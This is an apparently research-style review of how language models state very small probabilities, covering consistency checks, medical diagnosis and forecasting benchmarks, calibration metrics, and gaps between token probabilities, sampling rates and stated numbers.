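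Li and colleagues tested this rule on 160 items, such as pairs of sentences, each with three possible labels. For every label, they asked separately whether it applied and whether it did not. The two probabilities that Qwen3.8-27B wrote had a sum that differed from 100% by 12.2 percentage points on average. In 57 of 480 pairs of answers, both probabilities were on the same side of 50%, so a 50% cut-off would have accepted or rejected both a statement and its negation. Jev's sums were off by 6.4 points on average, about five times what variation between repeated calls would produce. Li and colleagues rounded all answers to two decimals, so they could not measure this inconsistency below one percent. However, an error of even one percentage point would be more than 40 times as large as a probability of 0.024%.

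A consistency measure has to take this into account. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, calculate how much someone could be sure of winning by betting against a pair of inconsistent forecasts. If a forecaster gives probability a to an event and b to its complement, their measure is

V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

Forecasts of 50% for an event and 60% for its complement give a V of about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for failing the check. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but give 0.057, because errors near 0% and 100% count for more. The check is still lenient at very low probabilities. If a model gave four of a kind 1% and its complement 99.976%, V would be only 0.007, so the pair would pass even though the answers imply probabilities of 1% and 0.024% for the same event,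 a 42-fold difference.

Passing the check doesn't rule out shrinkage toward 50% either. If a model raises 0% to 8.3% and lowers 100% to 91.7%, both answers are badly wrong but still add up to 100%.

### Asking about the parts

If an event is split into non-overlapping parts that cover every way it can happen, the probabilities of the parts should add up to the probability of the whole. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) describes how people's estimates for the parts add up to more than their estimate for the whole, and how the excess grows with the number of parts. It explains this through the rival theory to the Bayesian Sampler, in which people misread each case with probability d. This gives every estimate an intercept of d, so the intercepts add up to nd across n parts but only d for the whole, which leaves an excess of (n − 1)d.

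Four of a kind has 13 parts, one for each rank (such as four kings), each with a probability of 1 in 54,145. With d at 1%, the 13 estimates would add up to about 13%, while a single question about four of a kind would give about 1%. The true total is 0.024%, so the sum would be about 540 times too high. A floor of 1% would have almost the same effect.

Jev's probabilities for Li and colleagues' three labels added up to 114% on average instead of 100%. The misreading model would explain this total if d were 14%, but it also predicts that the answers for a label and its negation should add up to 100% on average. Jev's added up to 105%, so random misreading alone doesn't explain its errors. Rescaling the three answers to add up to 100% wouldn't help much with small probabilities. With a total of 114%, it would lower an answer of 1% to 0.88%, which is still 37 times the probability of four of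 a kind.

Listing parts can also lower an estimate. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) discusses an experiment in which people gave death from disease a lower probability when the question described it as death from pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease. Mentioning unlikely parts may have made the whole seem less likely. Li and colleagues tested whether listing parts would raise a probability by asking whether "either" of two labels applied instead of whether the third did not apply. The probability did not rise in Jev or Qwen3.8-27B.

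Asking related questions together can change the answers. Jhang gave models descriptions of people and asked for the probability of one trait, then of that trait combined with another. For a keen birdwatcher, the first question was whether he drives a truck, and the second was whether he drives a truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. The second can't be more likely than the first. Compared with asking both in a single prompt, asking in separate calls raised the second answer relative to the first by 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash. A shift of that size could double the estimate for an event at 2%. Asking the questions together makes the logical relation easier to notice, but it also lets the first answer influence the next.

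Splitting a rare event into successive conditions works better than listing its versions. In a five-card poker hand, the chance of getting at least three cards of the same rank is 2.28%. Given that, the chance of four is 1.05%, so the overall chance of four is 0.024%. Rounding both figures to whole percentages still gives 2% × 1%, or 0.02%. A model that never answers below 1% can therefore produce a much smaller estimate if its answers are multiplied. But errors also multiply, so if both answers are twice the true value, the result is four times too high. On Schoenegger and colleagues' ordinary forecasting questions, a prompt to decompose the event made no significant difference to accuracy.

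### Reasoning before the answer

A longer chain of thought shouldn't systematically raise or lower an estimate unless it brings in a calculation or relevant evidence. In Kauk's study, the amount of reasoning made little difference. Compared with medium reasoning, switching reasoning off multiplied the odds of the stated event by 1.05, and maximum reasoning multiplied them by 1.07. These changes would raise a 10% estimate to 10.4% and 10.6%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant.

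Reasoning had a clearer effect on the models' 90% intervals than on their central estimates. Compared with medium reasoning, maximum reasoning raised the upper end by 2.7 percentage points. Turning reasoning off narrowed the interval, lowering the upper end by 1.5 points and raising the lower end by 0.5. The central estimate hardly moved, perhaps because the question has no agreed method of calculation. For a question that does, such as the probability of a poker hand, reasoning could replace a guess of 1% with the exact answer.

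Older models' forecasts were more sensitive to requests for reasoning. In Schoenegger and colleagues' tests, forecasts were on average 13.4 percentage points away from 50% with the basic prompt, 17.2 with step-by-step reasoning and 19.9 with Bayesian reasoning. The Bayesian prompt made forecasts significantly less accurate on this question set, though a prompt that moves answers toward the extremes might help with rare events.

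Asking a model to explain its answer can also introduce mistakes. In Petridis and colleagues' study, asking for explanations made most models' numbers for "very unlikely" more consistent. But GPT-5.4 nano sometimes gave "impossible" a probability of 50%, and in one case its reasoning led it to 90%. When estimates for a rare event are averaged, one such misreading can outweigh many good answers.

### One run or several

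Repeated runs of the same prompt should vary only through random sampling. Kauk ran every prompt five times and found a reliability of 0.54 for a single run. This means that 54% of the variance in single answers came from lasting differences between models and their settings, and the rest from variation between runs. For the average of k runs, the standard formula is

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r),

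where r is the reliability of one run. With r = 0.54 and k = 5, the result is 0.85, which matches Kauk's figure for the five-run average. Reliability also depends on how much the models differ. Most of them answered near 10%, so even modest variation between runs could make it hard to rank them.

Averaging several runs reduces random variation but not a bias they share, and the choice of average matters when probabilities are small. Suppose five runs give 0.02%, 0.02%, 0.03%, 0.1% and 1%. The median is 0.03%, the geometric mean is 0.065% and the ordinary mean is 0.23%, with the 1% answer contributing 85% of the ordinary mean. The median is safer if the 1% came from a formatting habit, but it discards the most important answer if the 1% reflects a real danger. The tester should read the reasoning, where it is available, before choosing an average.

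Asking for several estimates in one reply takes less compute than asking for each in a separate call, but the estimates are not independent. In one of Jhang's examples, GPT-6.1 Sol gave 2% as a direct answer to the question about the truck-driving birdwatcher. In a separate call, it gave five estimates from 0.5% to 5%, whose weighted average was 1.925%. In later tests with other questions, asking for weights as well as estimates increased the average error by 2.75 percentage points on problems with a calculable answer. Using the weights to average a given set of estimates changed the error by only about 0.05 points, so most of the increase came from asking for the weights rather than from using them. Those problems had answers well above one percent. When the true probability is near zero, estimates can fall much further above it than below it, so an ordinary average is likely to be too high.

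## Small stated probabilities compared with known answers and outcomes

A tester can check a stated probability against a calculation, against statistics on similar cases, or against what later happens. These comparisons support different conclusions below one percent:

| Comparison | Example | What it can show below one percent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Four of a kind in five cards | The exact error in a single answer | The model may calculate or remember the answer instead of estimating it |
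| Statistics | A patient's chance of having a disease | The rough size of the error in a single answer | The statistics may be imprecise or describe a slightly different group |
| Later outcomes | Whether a team wins a championship | The average error over hundreds or thousands of forecasts | Very few of the events happen |

### Calculated answers

One outcome is very weak evidence about a small probability. If a model gives a bank a 0.1% chance of failing and the bank survives, that fits a true probability of 0.001% or 10% about equally well. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) avoids this problem by simulating peer review, covert transfer of information, and credit risk. It generates each case from known rules, calculates the exact probability of every outcome, and then turns the case into a written memo. It tested 16 models and showed them 25 memos with known outcomes for each test case.

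They compared the models' probabilities with the exact ones using KL divergence. For a yes-or-no event with true probability p and stated probability q, its usual form is

KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Stating a 1% probability for four of a kind is 42 times too high but gives a KL divergence of only 0.009, while stating 40% for a fair coin toss gives 0.020. An average over common and rare events is therefore a poor measure of accuracy on the rare ones, even when the tester knows every true probability, so the tester has to report results for rare events separately.

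Games of chance are simpler to set up. When all outcomes are equally likely, the probability of an event is the number of outcomes in which it happens divided by the total number of outcomes. *CombEval* (2026) tests whether models can do this counting. It generates new problems and solves each one exactly with a program. New problems matter because a model may correctly apply the standard formula for choosing k items from n but fail when the problem adds a condition.

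A model could have memorized that four of a kind has a probability of 0.024%, since many books and websites give the figure. Dealing six cards instead of five raises the probability to 0.072%, and removing the aces from the deck raises the five-card probability to 0.031%. A model that answers 0.024% to all three questions is probably reciting the figure. Removing a single card from the deck would not be a useful test, because the probability stays at exactly 1 in 4,165, or about 0.024%.

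*Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) reports a test of one of Google's Gemma models on 480 dice events and their complements. The model did better when it saw an event and its complement together and reasoned before answering. The two answers then nearly always added up to 100%, but the average squared error was still 0.07, or a typical error of about 26 percentage points. Rolls in this test can be very rare (six sixes on six dice has a probability of 1 in 46,656), but an average error that large does not show how the model handled them. Current reasoning models should do much better because they can calculate the answers, but that would not test whether they can estimate a small probability.

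### Five diagnostic cases

*Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (Rodman, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) compared how well OpenAI's GPT-4 and 553 clinicians estimated the chance that a patient has a disease, including the pretest probability, which is the chance before a test result is known. The clinicians had answered a survey in 2018 and 2019, and included 290 resident physicians, 202 attending physicians, and 61 nurse practitioners or physician assistants. The survey had five cases, each with a reference answer from the scientific literature. Rodman and colleagues ran each case 100 times through GPT-4, with a prompt that required it to give a number.

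Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, repeated the test with o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Two of the cases had pretest probabilities of about 1% or less. The table gives the median answers, with the number of times each exceeds the top of the reference range in brackets:

| Case | Reference | Clinicians | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
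|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, before the test | 0.2–0.3% | 5% (17) | 1.4% (5) | 0.3% (within range) |
| Breast cancer, after a negative result | Below 0.05% | 5% (100) | 0.2% (4) | 0.1% (2) |
| Urinary tract infection, before the test | 0–1% | 20% (20) | 26% (26) | 15% (15) |
| Urinary tract infection, after a negative result | 0–0.1% | 5% (50) | 5% (50) | 1% (10) |

Rodman and colleagues round GPT-4's first answer to 1% in their table, and the 1.4% comes from the later paper. The ratios are minimums, because the true probability could be lower than the top of the range. They are also approximate for the smallest answers. Because o1-preview's 0.1% is rounded, its ratio of 2 could be anywhere from 1 to 3.

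The question in the urinary case used the label "urinary tract infection", but the patient actually had asymptomatic bacteriuria (bacteria in the urine without symptoms). Some clinicians recognized the mislabeling, but GPT-4 did not identify it and probably estimated the risk as if the label were correct. The large errors in this case therefore have little to do with how small the probabilities were, and more decimal places would not have reduced them.

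GPT-4's median in this case was further from the truth than the clinicians' median, but its average error was smaller, at 26.2 percentage points compared with 32.2. The clinicians' answers varied much more, and at least a quarter were 50% or higher.

The breast cancer case is better evidence about small probabilities. GPT-4's answers were about five times too high and very consistent, with the middle half between 1.4% and 1.5%. It may have reproduced a published figure for a different risk. The middle half of o1-preview's answers ran from 0.1% to 0.5%, which is direct evidence against a 1% floor in that model, at least for this question.

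Brodeur and colleagues conclude that o1-preview performed about as well as GPT-4 overall, with a clear improvement only in a case about heart disease. When error is measured as a ratio, o1-preview also improved in the breast cancer case. The papers use percentage error, which can reach thousands of percent for an overestimate but never exceeds 100% for an underestimate. For the probability of breast cancer before the test, the average percentage error was 466% for GPT-4 and 98% for o1-preview. A model that called the disease impossible by answering 0% every time would have scored 100%, almost the same as o1-preview.

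A model's estimate after a test result can also be accurate when its estimate before the test was wrong. GPT-4's median after a positive breast cancer test was 7.8%, within the reference range of 3% to 9%. By Bayes' rule, a test result multiplies the odds of disease by a fixed factor. Going from the middle of the reference range before the test (0.25%) to the middle of the range after it (6%) requires a factor of about 25, but GPT-4's medians imply a factor of about 6. Its initial estimate was too high and it then raised the odds by too little, so the two errors roughly cancelled out.

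In the fifth case, which was a statistics problem, GPT-4 calculated the correct answer of 2%. The clinicians' median was 95%.

Two cases, even when run 100 times, are too few to support a general claim about rare diseases. The models may also have seen the answers in training, since the survey's results appeared in a journal in 2021 and o1-preview's training data ran until October 2023. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with models from 2025 or 2026. The results also apply only to stated probabilities, since the token probability of a diagnosis is not its pretest probability, as *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* points out.

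### Forecasts since 2024

Early forecasting systems built on language models tended to avoid very low probabilities. In 2024, a developer of one such system reported that its models seldom went below about 5%, even when the evidence supported a lower number. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, saw a similar pattern that year when comparing professional forecasters with bots built on language models. The professionals were willing to go below 2% or above 90%, while the bots stayed closer to 50%.

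In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on questions from Kalshi, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. Their benchmark, Prophet Arena, covered 1,367 events resolved by October 2025, about three-quarters of them in sport. These events had 72,136 yes-or-no questions in total, about 53 per event, such as whether a particular team would win a championship. If only one of 53 outcomes can happen, their average probability is below 2%, so the data probably include many outcomes with probabilities below one percent.

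Forecasts below 10% and above 90% were common, and those from OpenAI's o3, the best-calibrated model, were almost always right. But they would also be almost always right if o3 assigned 1% to events with a true probability of 0.01%. The lowest group in the calibration results covers 0% to 10%, so it doesn't show how many forecasts fell below 1%.

Yang and colleagues compared forecasts with market prices for outcomes that did happen, and found that most models were more cautious than the market, usually giving these outcomes lower probabilities. Meta's Llama 4 Scout rarely came close to 100% even when the market did, while GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 followed the market more closely. If the market gives an event 99% and a cautious model gives it 95%, the model's implied probability that the event won't happen is 5%, five times the market's 1%.

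This comparison has two weaknesses for very small probabilities. The models saw the market prices in their prompts, so a low forecast could be copied from a low price. The prices of "yes" and "no" contracts also may not add up to exactly $1 because of transaction fees. A discrepancy of one cent is one percentage point, as large as the whole range below 1%.

Yang and colleagues also asked each model for a yes-or-no answer ten times and used the share of "yes" answers as the forecast. This method can't produce a value between 0% and 10%. On a set of 100 events, it worsened GPT-5's Brier score from 0.165 to 0.239.

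By early 2026, the bots had nearly caught up with the professionals in average accuracy. Metaculus compares them with a score that, for an event that happens, is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability).

If the event doesn't happen, the score uses the probabilities that the bots and professionals gave to "no". A team of ten leading bots averaged −20.0 against ten professionals in the second quarter of 2025, and −1.25 in a tournament from January to April 2026. The first score means the bots gave the actual outcomes probabilities about 18% lower, on average, than the professionals did, and the second means about 1% lower. The 95% confidence interval for the 2026 score was −4.9 to 2.4, so the remaining gap could easily be due to chance.

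These scores don't show whether the bots have become more willing to go below 1%, or whether they are right to do so. Suppose the bots say 1% and the professionals say 0.01%. If the event doesn't happen, the bots lose about 1 point. If it does, they gain about 460 points, which would raise their average over the tournament's 99 shared questions by 4.7, more than enough to reverse the overall result. Only 63 of the shared questions had yes-or-no answers. Even if every forecast on them had been below 1% and none of the events had happened, the rule of three would show only that the events' average probability was below about 5%.

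A bot's lowest forecast may also be set by its software rather than by the language model. In a survey after an earlier tournament, held in fall 2025, 38% of the prizewinners who responded said their bots capped forecasts at a maximum or minimum. Capping was more common among the top 15 winners (47%) than in the bottom half (29%). It protects a bot from losing hundreds of points on one misunderstood question but creates a floor even if the underlying model has none. Metaculus's own bots prompt a model five times for a percentage from 0 to 100 and combine the answers, so one very low answer may not be reflected in the final forecast.

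### Hundredfold errors in calibration plots and average scores

A calibration plot displays the bins used to calculate expected calibration error. With ten equal bins, as in Prophet Arena, a forecast of 0.01% goes into the same bin as one of 9%. This invented example shows how a hundredfold error can disappear:

| Stated probability | Number of forecasts | True probability | Events predicted | Events expected |
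|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,000 | 0.01% | 50 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 6% | 250 | 300 |
| Whole bin | 10,000 | 3.005% on average | 300 | 300.5 |

The bin looks perfectly calibrated, although half of its forecasts are 100 times too high. The forecasts for the more common events are slightly too low, which cancels out the error because those events make up nearly all the events that occur in the bin.

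The error would be hard to see even without this cancellation. If a fifth of a model's forecasts had this error, the model's expected calibration error would rise by at most 0.002. In Prophet Arena, the models' calibration errors ranged from 0.030 to 0.165.

The Brier score is even less sensitive, since stating 1% instead of 0.01% adds only about 0.0001 to it. GPT-5 scored 0.184 in Prophet Arena, with a margin of error of 0.006, which is 60 times that increase. A model could make this mistake on every question without changing its rank.

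Many test sets also contain few rare events. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested six models on 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, another prediction market. The models saw only the questions, with no news or prices. On the more recent half, the four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192. Giving every question a probability equal to the overall share of "yes" outcomes would have scored about 0.216. That score means the less common answer came up about 32% of the time, so the typical question was not about a rare event.

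The study also separates the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between the forecasts in each bin and the observed frequency, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones, and uncertainty depends only on how common the events are. For a Claude Opus model on the recent questions, reliability was 0.012, resolution was 0.034 and uncertainty was 0.215, which gives a Brier score of 0.193 (0.012 − 0.034 + 0.215). A reliability of 0.012 corresponds to a typical gap of about 11 percentage points, 11 times the width of the range below 1%. The Claude models also tended to make similar errors on the same questions, which suggests they were hedging in similar ways. Some hedging was probably sensible, since the models had no information beyond the question.

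Bins that widen by a constant factor, such as 0.01% to 0.1%, 0.1% to 1% and 1% to 10%, would work better for rare events, especially if the tester reports the number of events predicted and observed in each. In the invented example, separating the forecasts of 1% from those of 5% would reveal the error, because the model predicted 50 events and probably at most one happened. With 100 forecasts of 1%, however, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no events even if the forecasts were correct. About 300 such forecasts would be enough to expose a hundredfold overestimate, but confirming a probability of 0.01% would take far more.

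### Forecasts of rapid growth

Calibration can also fail for extreme values of a quantity, such as the number of cases in an epidemic. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) describes earlier work showing that forecasts can pass standard calibration tests and still be unreliable for extreme events. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found a problem of this kind that was worse in more capable language models.

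Instead of asking for the probability of one event, they asked for five points of a distribution: the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles. The outcome should exceed the 90th percentile one time in ten. They scored the whole distribution with the continuous ranked probability score,

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz,

where F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, y is the actual outcome, and 1[z ≥ y] is 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise. This is the same as adding up Brier scores for every possible threshold.

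The table shows how forecast quality varied with general capability, which they measured with an index that combines many benchmarks. A negative correlation means that more capable models made worse forecasts:

| Series | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Simulated strategy game, longest forecasts | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics that peak and decline | −0.62 |
| Simulated straight-line growth with a sudden drop | +0.61 |
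| COVID-19 cases | −0.54 |
| US house prices, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |
| Prices during hyperinflation | −0.59 |
| US measles cases, 16 weeks ahead | −0.42 |

The problem occurred when growth was faster than linear and could suddenly stop. More capable models were better at recognizing exponential growth, but they also extended it further. In the strategy game, their 90th percentiles were more accurate than those of weaker models over the shortest period and less accurate over the longest. Their 10th percentiles showed no comparable change.

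Tests with a single threshold can miss how much a model overstates the chance of an extreme outcome. Suppose two models each give a 30% chance that an epidemic will exceed 1,000 cases, and it ends with 500. Both get a Brier score of 0.09, even if one model's 90th percentile was 2,000 cases and the other's was 2 million. The second model overstated the chance of a catastrophe far more. The standard penalty for a 90th percentile above the outcome is a tenth of the distance between them, which is 150 for the first model and 199,950 for the second. In the strategy game, more capable models did better on the Brier score for yes-or-no questions but worse on the CRPS.

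In experiments with two sizes of Llama 3.1, increasing the model's size and training the base model to be an assistant each made the problem worse. Telling models what the numbers represented reversed the pattern for COVID-19 but had no effect for hyperinflation, although the models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 checks. When forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilize them but still followed the trend, and its median forecast was about seven million times too high.

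The measles result is the strongest real-world evidence. Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because their trends had broken, which puts any model that extends a trend at a disadvantage. For measles, they used every suitable season from 1928 to 1962, whether or not it had a severe outbreak. More capable models gave high 90th percentiles, which were closer to the largest outbreaks but too high in the many ordinary seasons.

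None of these forecasts went beyond the 90th percentile, so the study measured no probability below 10%. A model whose 90th percentile is far too high probably also overstates the chance of even larger values, but the size of that error is unknown. Asking for the 99th and 99.9th percentiles would test smaller probabilities, though even the measles dataset might be too small. It contains 1,339 series, so about 13 outcomes should exceed a well-calibrated 99th percentile, and only one or two should exceed the 99.9th.

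## When internal probabilities and stated numbers disagree

The gap that papers report between a model's internal and stated probabilities can be any of several mismatches between its stated probabilities, token probabilities and sampling rates. Some of these mismatches would appear even in a model that estimated every event perfectly.

### Four comparisons for one event

Suppose a bag holds 999 white marbles and one red one, and a woman draws a marble without looking. The probability that she draws the red one is 0.1%. These invented results show how one model could produce four different gaps:

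| Comparison | One value | The other value |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" token and stated percentage | Asked whether she will draw the red marble, the model gives "Yes" a token probability of 0.0001% | Asked for the chance, it writes 0.1% |
| Outcome word and odds in the prompt | After "The marble she drew was", "red" has a token probability of 3% | The numbers of marbles imply 0.1% |
| Average over number tokens and number written | The average is 0.13% | The model writes 0% |
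| Sampling rate and requested rate | The model answers "red" in none of 10,000 runs | The prompt asked for "red" 0.1% of the time, or about 10 runs |

The low probability of "Yes" is not necessarily a mistake. The question asks for a prediction, and the best prediction for an unlikely event is "No", so a model that always gives the best prediction will make "Yes" very unlikely whether the event has a probability of 0.1% or 10%. The token probability should match the event's probability only if the model has learned to answer "Yes" as often as such events happen.

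The 3% for "red" may also be reasonable. As with plane crashes, string probabilities depend on what people choose to write about, and a writer who mentions a single red marble often intends for it to be drawn. But if the prompt tells the model to match its token probabilities to the proportions of marbles, 3% is 30 times too high.

Suppose a model must answer with a whole percentage and gives "0" a token probability of 91%, "1" 8% and "5" 1%. The average answer, weighted by token probability, is (0 × 91%) + (1 × 8%) + (5 × 1%), or 0.13%. At temperature 0 the model writes 0%, so the average is much closer to the truth than the written answer. The average is also sensitive to small changes in token probability, since moving one percentage point from "0" to "50" would raise it to 0.63%. No published study seems to have compared such averages with the single number a model writes for events this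 rare.

The sampling rate is the clearest failure of the four, because the prompt specifies the right value. Chance is unlikely to explain it, since a model that answered "red" 0.1% of the time would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of never doing so in 10,000 runs.

### "Yes" tokens and real patients

*Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* compared "Yes" tokens with stated percentages for 660 patients at a large US medical center. Physicians had reviewed the patients' charts and found sepsis in 43% of them, arrhythmia in 16% and congestive heart failure in 11%. The researchers turned each patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results into text, gave it to Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama3-70B-chat, and obtained probabilities in three ways:

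- They asked whether the patient had the condition, with "A" for yes and "B" for no, and applied the softmax to the logits of those two options.
- They asked how likely the condition was and read the percentage in the reply.
- They extracted the model's final activations and trained a separate classifier, XGBoost, to predict the diagnosis from them.

For comparison, XGBoost was also trained directly on the patients' data. The main score was the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen patient without it. The token probabilities averaged 49.9% and the stated percentages 50.9%, neither distinguishable from the 50% that guessing gives. The classifier trained on activations did better, and for sepsis it nearly matched the one trained directly on the patients' data.

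The token probabilities all fell between 32.3% and 33.7% for every patient and condition. A constant answer of 33% would be off by about 10 percentage points for sepsis, 17 for arrhythmia and 22 for heart failure, which is close to the calibration errors the study reports for this method. For a disease with a probability of 0.1%, the same answer would be 330 times the true probability. The study included no condition that rare, and both models are now old.

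These results don't show that the models had an accurate internal estimate they failed to state. The token probabilities were no better than the stated ones. The classifier could have succeeded without such an estimate, because the activations carry information about the laboratory results in the prompt, and it could have learned what those results mean from the 660 diagnoses.

### When the prompt fixes the odds

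*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) tests models on short texts that give the odds, so the right answer is known. In one text, Tommy reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the paper measures the token probabilities of "blue" and "red" as the next word. GPT-4o gave "red" 99.7%, although the right figure is just over 50%. The prompt had told GPT-4o to match its probabilities to the numbers in the text, so the model can't have been treating the text as an ordinary story.

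Researchers tested 12 models on 165,000 problems about colours, 33,600 word problems (such as which species of tree lightning struck) and 4,500 problems about picking a number from a range. On the colour problems, GPT-4o's probabilities were off by about 28 percentage points on average, converted from the paper's distance measure. Always giving 70% to the more numerous colour would have been off by about 11 points. Even a baseline that split the probability at random, with neither colour getting less than about 27%, beat every model on these problems.

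More lopsided odds helped some models but not others. This is how four of them divided the probability when the text mentioned 51 purple marbles and then 98 white ones:

| Model | "Purple" (should be 34%) | "White" (should be 66%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 1.4% | 98.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.7% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.8% | 0.2% |

GPT-4o came fairly close, and GPT-4-turbo put nearly all the probability on the more numerous colour. When purple was listed before white, GPT-4o-mini usually favoured purple, regardless of how many marbles there were of each colour. Anyone who read its token probability as the chance of drawing a white marble would mistake a 2-in-3 event for a 1-in-500 one.

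That 0.2% is a measured token probability, but the event it represents is common. In all of Lovering and colleagues' two-option problems, the less likely option had an implied probability of at least about 7%, so the results don't show what happens with 999 white marbles and one red. A model that favours the larger number would probably give "red" far too low a probability, while one that favours the first colour mentioned might give it nearly 100% if red came first.

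### Requested rates that turn into zero

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in only 2 of 100 calls when the prompt requested a rate of 45%. Yang and Zhang found the same pattern in all eight models they tested with requested rates from 0% to 100%. The response was nearly a step function, with models almost never answering "1" below 50% and almost always doing so above it. Raising Gemini's temperature to its maximum of 2 made almost no difference. The step even overrode strong preferences for particular words. Gemini strongly favoured "sun" over "moon" when the requested rate for "sun" was 50%, but never answered "sun" at 49%.

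A requested rate of 0.1% is far below the step, so these models would probably almost never answer "1". This error is smaller in percentage points than turning 45% into 2%, but it removes the rare answer almost entirely. Yang and Zhang made only 100 calls per rate, too few to check this.

Asking for several answers in one reply doesn't solve the problem. If a model should answer "1" 15% of the time and gives ten answers per reply, about 20% of replies should contain no "1", 35% should contain exactly one, and 18% should contain three or more. Most of the models in this test gave exactly one far too often, and Qwen 3 gave none in 98.8% of replies. The models seem to make each reply look typical of the requested rate. At 0.1%, a typical set of ten answers contains no "1", so a model that did this would never produce one.

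The models can often work out the right rate for an answer but fail to give it at that rate. In one problem, a fragment of RNA matched two genes equally well. Earlier, 1,000 fragments had matched gene A and 1,500 had matched gene B. All five tested models correctly calculated that they should answer "A" 40% of the time, but they almost always answered "B".

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports the same mismatch in GPT-4o. When the prompt asked for one answer at a time, with A at 70% and B at 30%, the model answered "A" in all 200 calls. When the prompt asked for the distribution itself, the model wrote 70% and 30%. In another test, an option with a requested rate of 5% should have come up about 10 times in 200 calls, but it never did.

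Changing the temperature helps little because the gaps between logits can be too large. For some of the requested distributions, the top token's logit was more than 14 higher than the next one's, which gives the second token a probability of less than one in a million. Producing a 70/30 split from a gap of 14 would take a temperature of about 17, and the interface allows at most 2.

Training a text predictor to be an assistant makes this mismatch worse. Jang and colleagues measured the share of a model's probability that would have to move to match the requested distribution. For OLMo-2, an openly released model, the share was 24% in the base model and rose to 32%, 41% and 44% over three further stages of training. A version of Qwen2.5 trained further on computer code, but not to follow instructions, did about as well as its base model.

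The failure isn't universal: some frontier models can match requested rates well below 1%, according to *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities*.

### Where stated confidence comes from

Most studies of how models produce stated probabilities look at confidence in an answer, which can imply the probability of an event. A model that answers "No" to the marble question with 99.9% confidence has in effect given the red marble a probability of 0.1%. But several of these studies limited answers to whole percentages or a few categories, so the models could not have stated 99.9%.

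Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced stated confidence through Google's Gemma 3 27B. The prompt contained a trivia question and the model's own answer, followed by a request to rate its confidence. The researchers altered the activations at different tokens to see which ones affected the rating:

- At the line break just after the answer, the changes raised or lowered the rating. Copying in the activations from another question also moved the rating toward the one for that question.
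- At the colon just before the answer, where the model computes the token probabilities for the answer's first token, the changes had no effect.

The model seems to assess its answer as soon as it has written it, before it reaches the request for a rating. Activations at the line break after the answer explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens explained only 10%, so stated confidence reflects more than token probabilities.

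A model's stated confidence seems to be partly separate from the information that predicts whether its answer is right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) used linear probes, which are simple models that predict a quantity from the position of the activations along one direction. One probe predicted how often Qwen2.5-7B answered each question correctly, and another predicted the confidence it stated. The accuracy probe's output correlated at 0.80 with actual accuracy, even though the prompt had not mentioned confidence. The two probes' directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine below 0.04 (1 would mean the same direction).

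A model's activations can be moved along a direction that separates high stated confidence from low. In Llama-3.1-8B, this changed the average stated confidence on mathematics questions from 45% to anywhere between 18% and 86%, so the direction affects the number the model writes.

The right angle is weaker evidence that the two signals are separate than it may seem, because almost any two directions chosen at random in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles. When Miao and Ungar calculated the directions by subtracting average activations instead, the cosine was 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence and −0.63 when it also solved the problem in the same reply. So the relationship between the two signals depends on both the prompt and the measurement method.

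*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) traced high confidence in wrong answers to a small set of components in the middle and later layers of two models, each with about three billion parameters. Adjusting ten of these components reduced the expected calibration error on one set of questions from 0.49 to 0.11 in the Qwen model and from 0.57 to 0.02 in the Llama model. Both models had been heavily overconfident, so a general reduction in confidence could explain much of the improvement. The method contrasts numbers of 70 and above with numbers from 0 to 30, so it groups 0% and 30% together as low.

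### Misreported beliefs or different questions

These gaps may arise because the model has an internal estimate and misreports it when it writes a number. Alternatively, token probabilities, sampling rates and stated numbers may measure different things, in which case there is little reason to expect them to match. In their paper on miscalibration, Hu and colleagues distinguish failures to follow a given distribution from confidence that doesn't match correctness, but they present this distinction as a way to diagnose failures, not to explain their causes.

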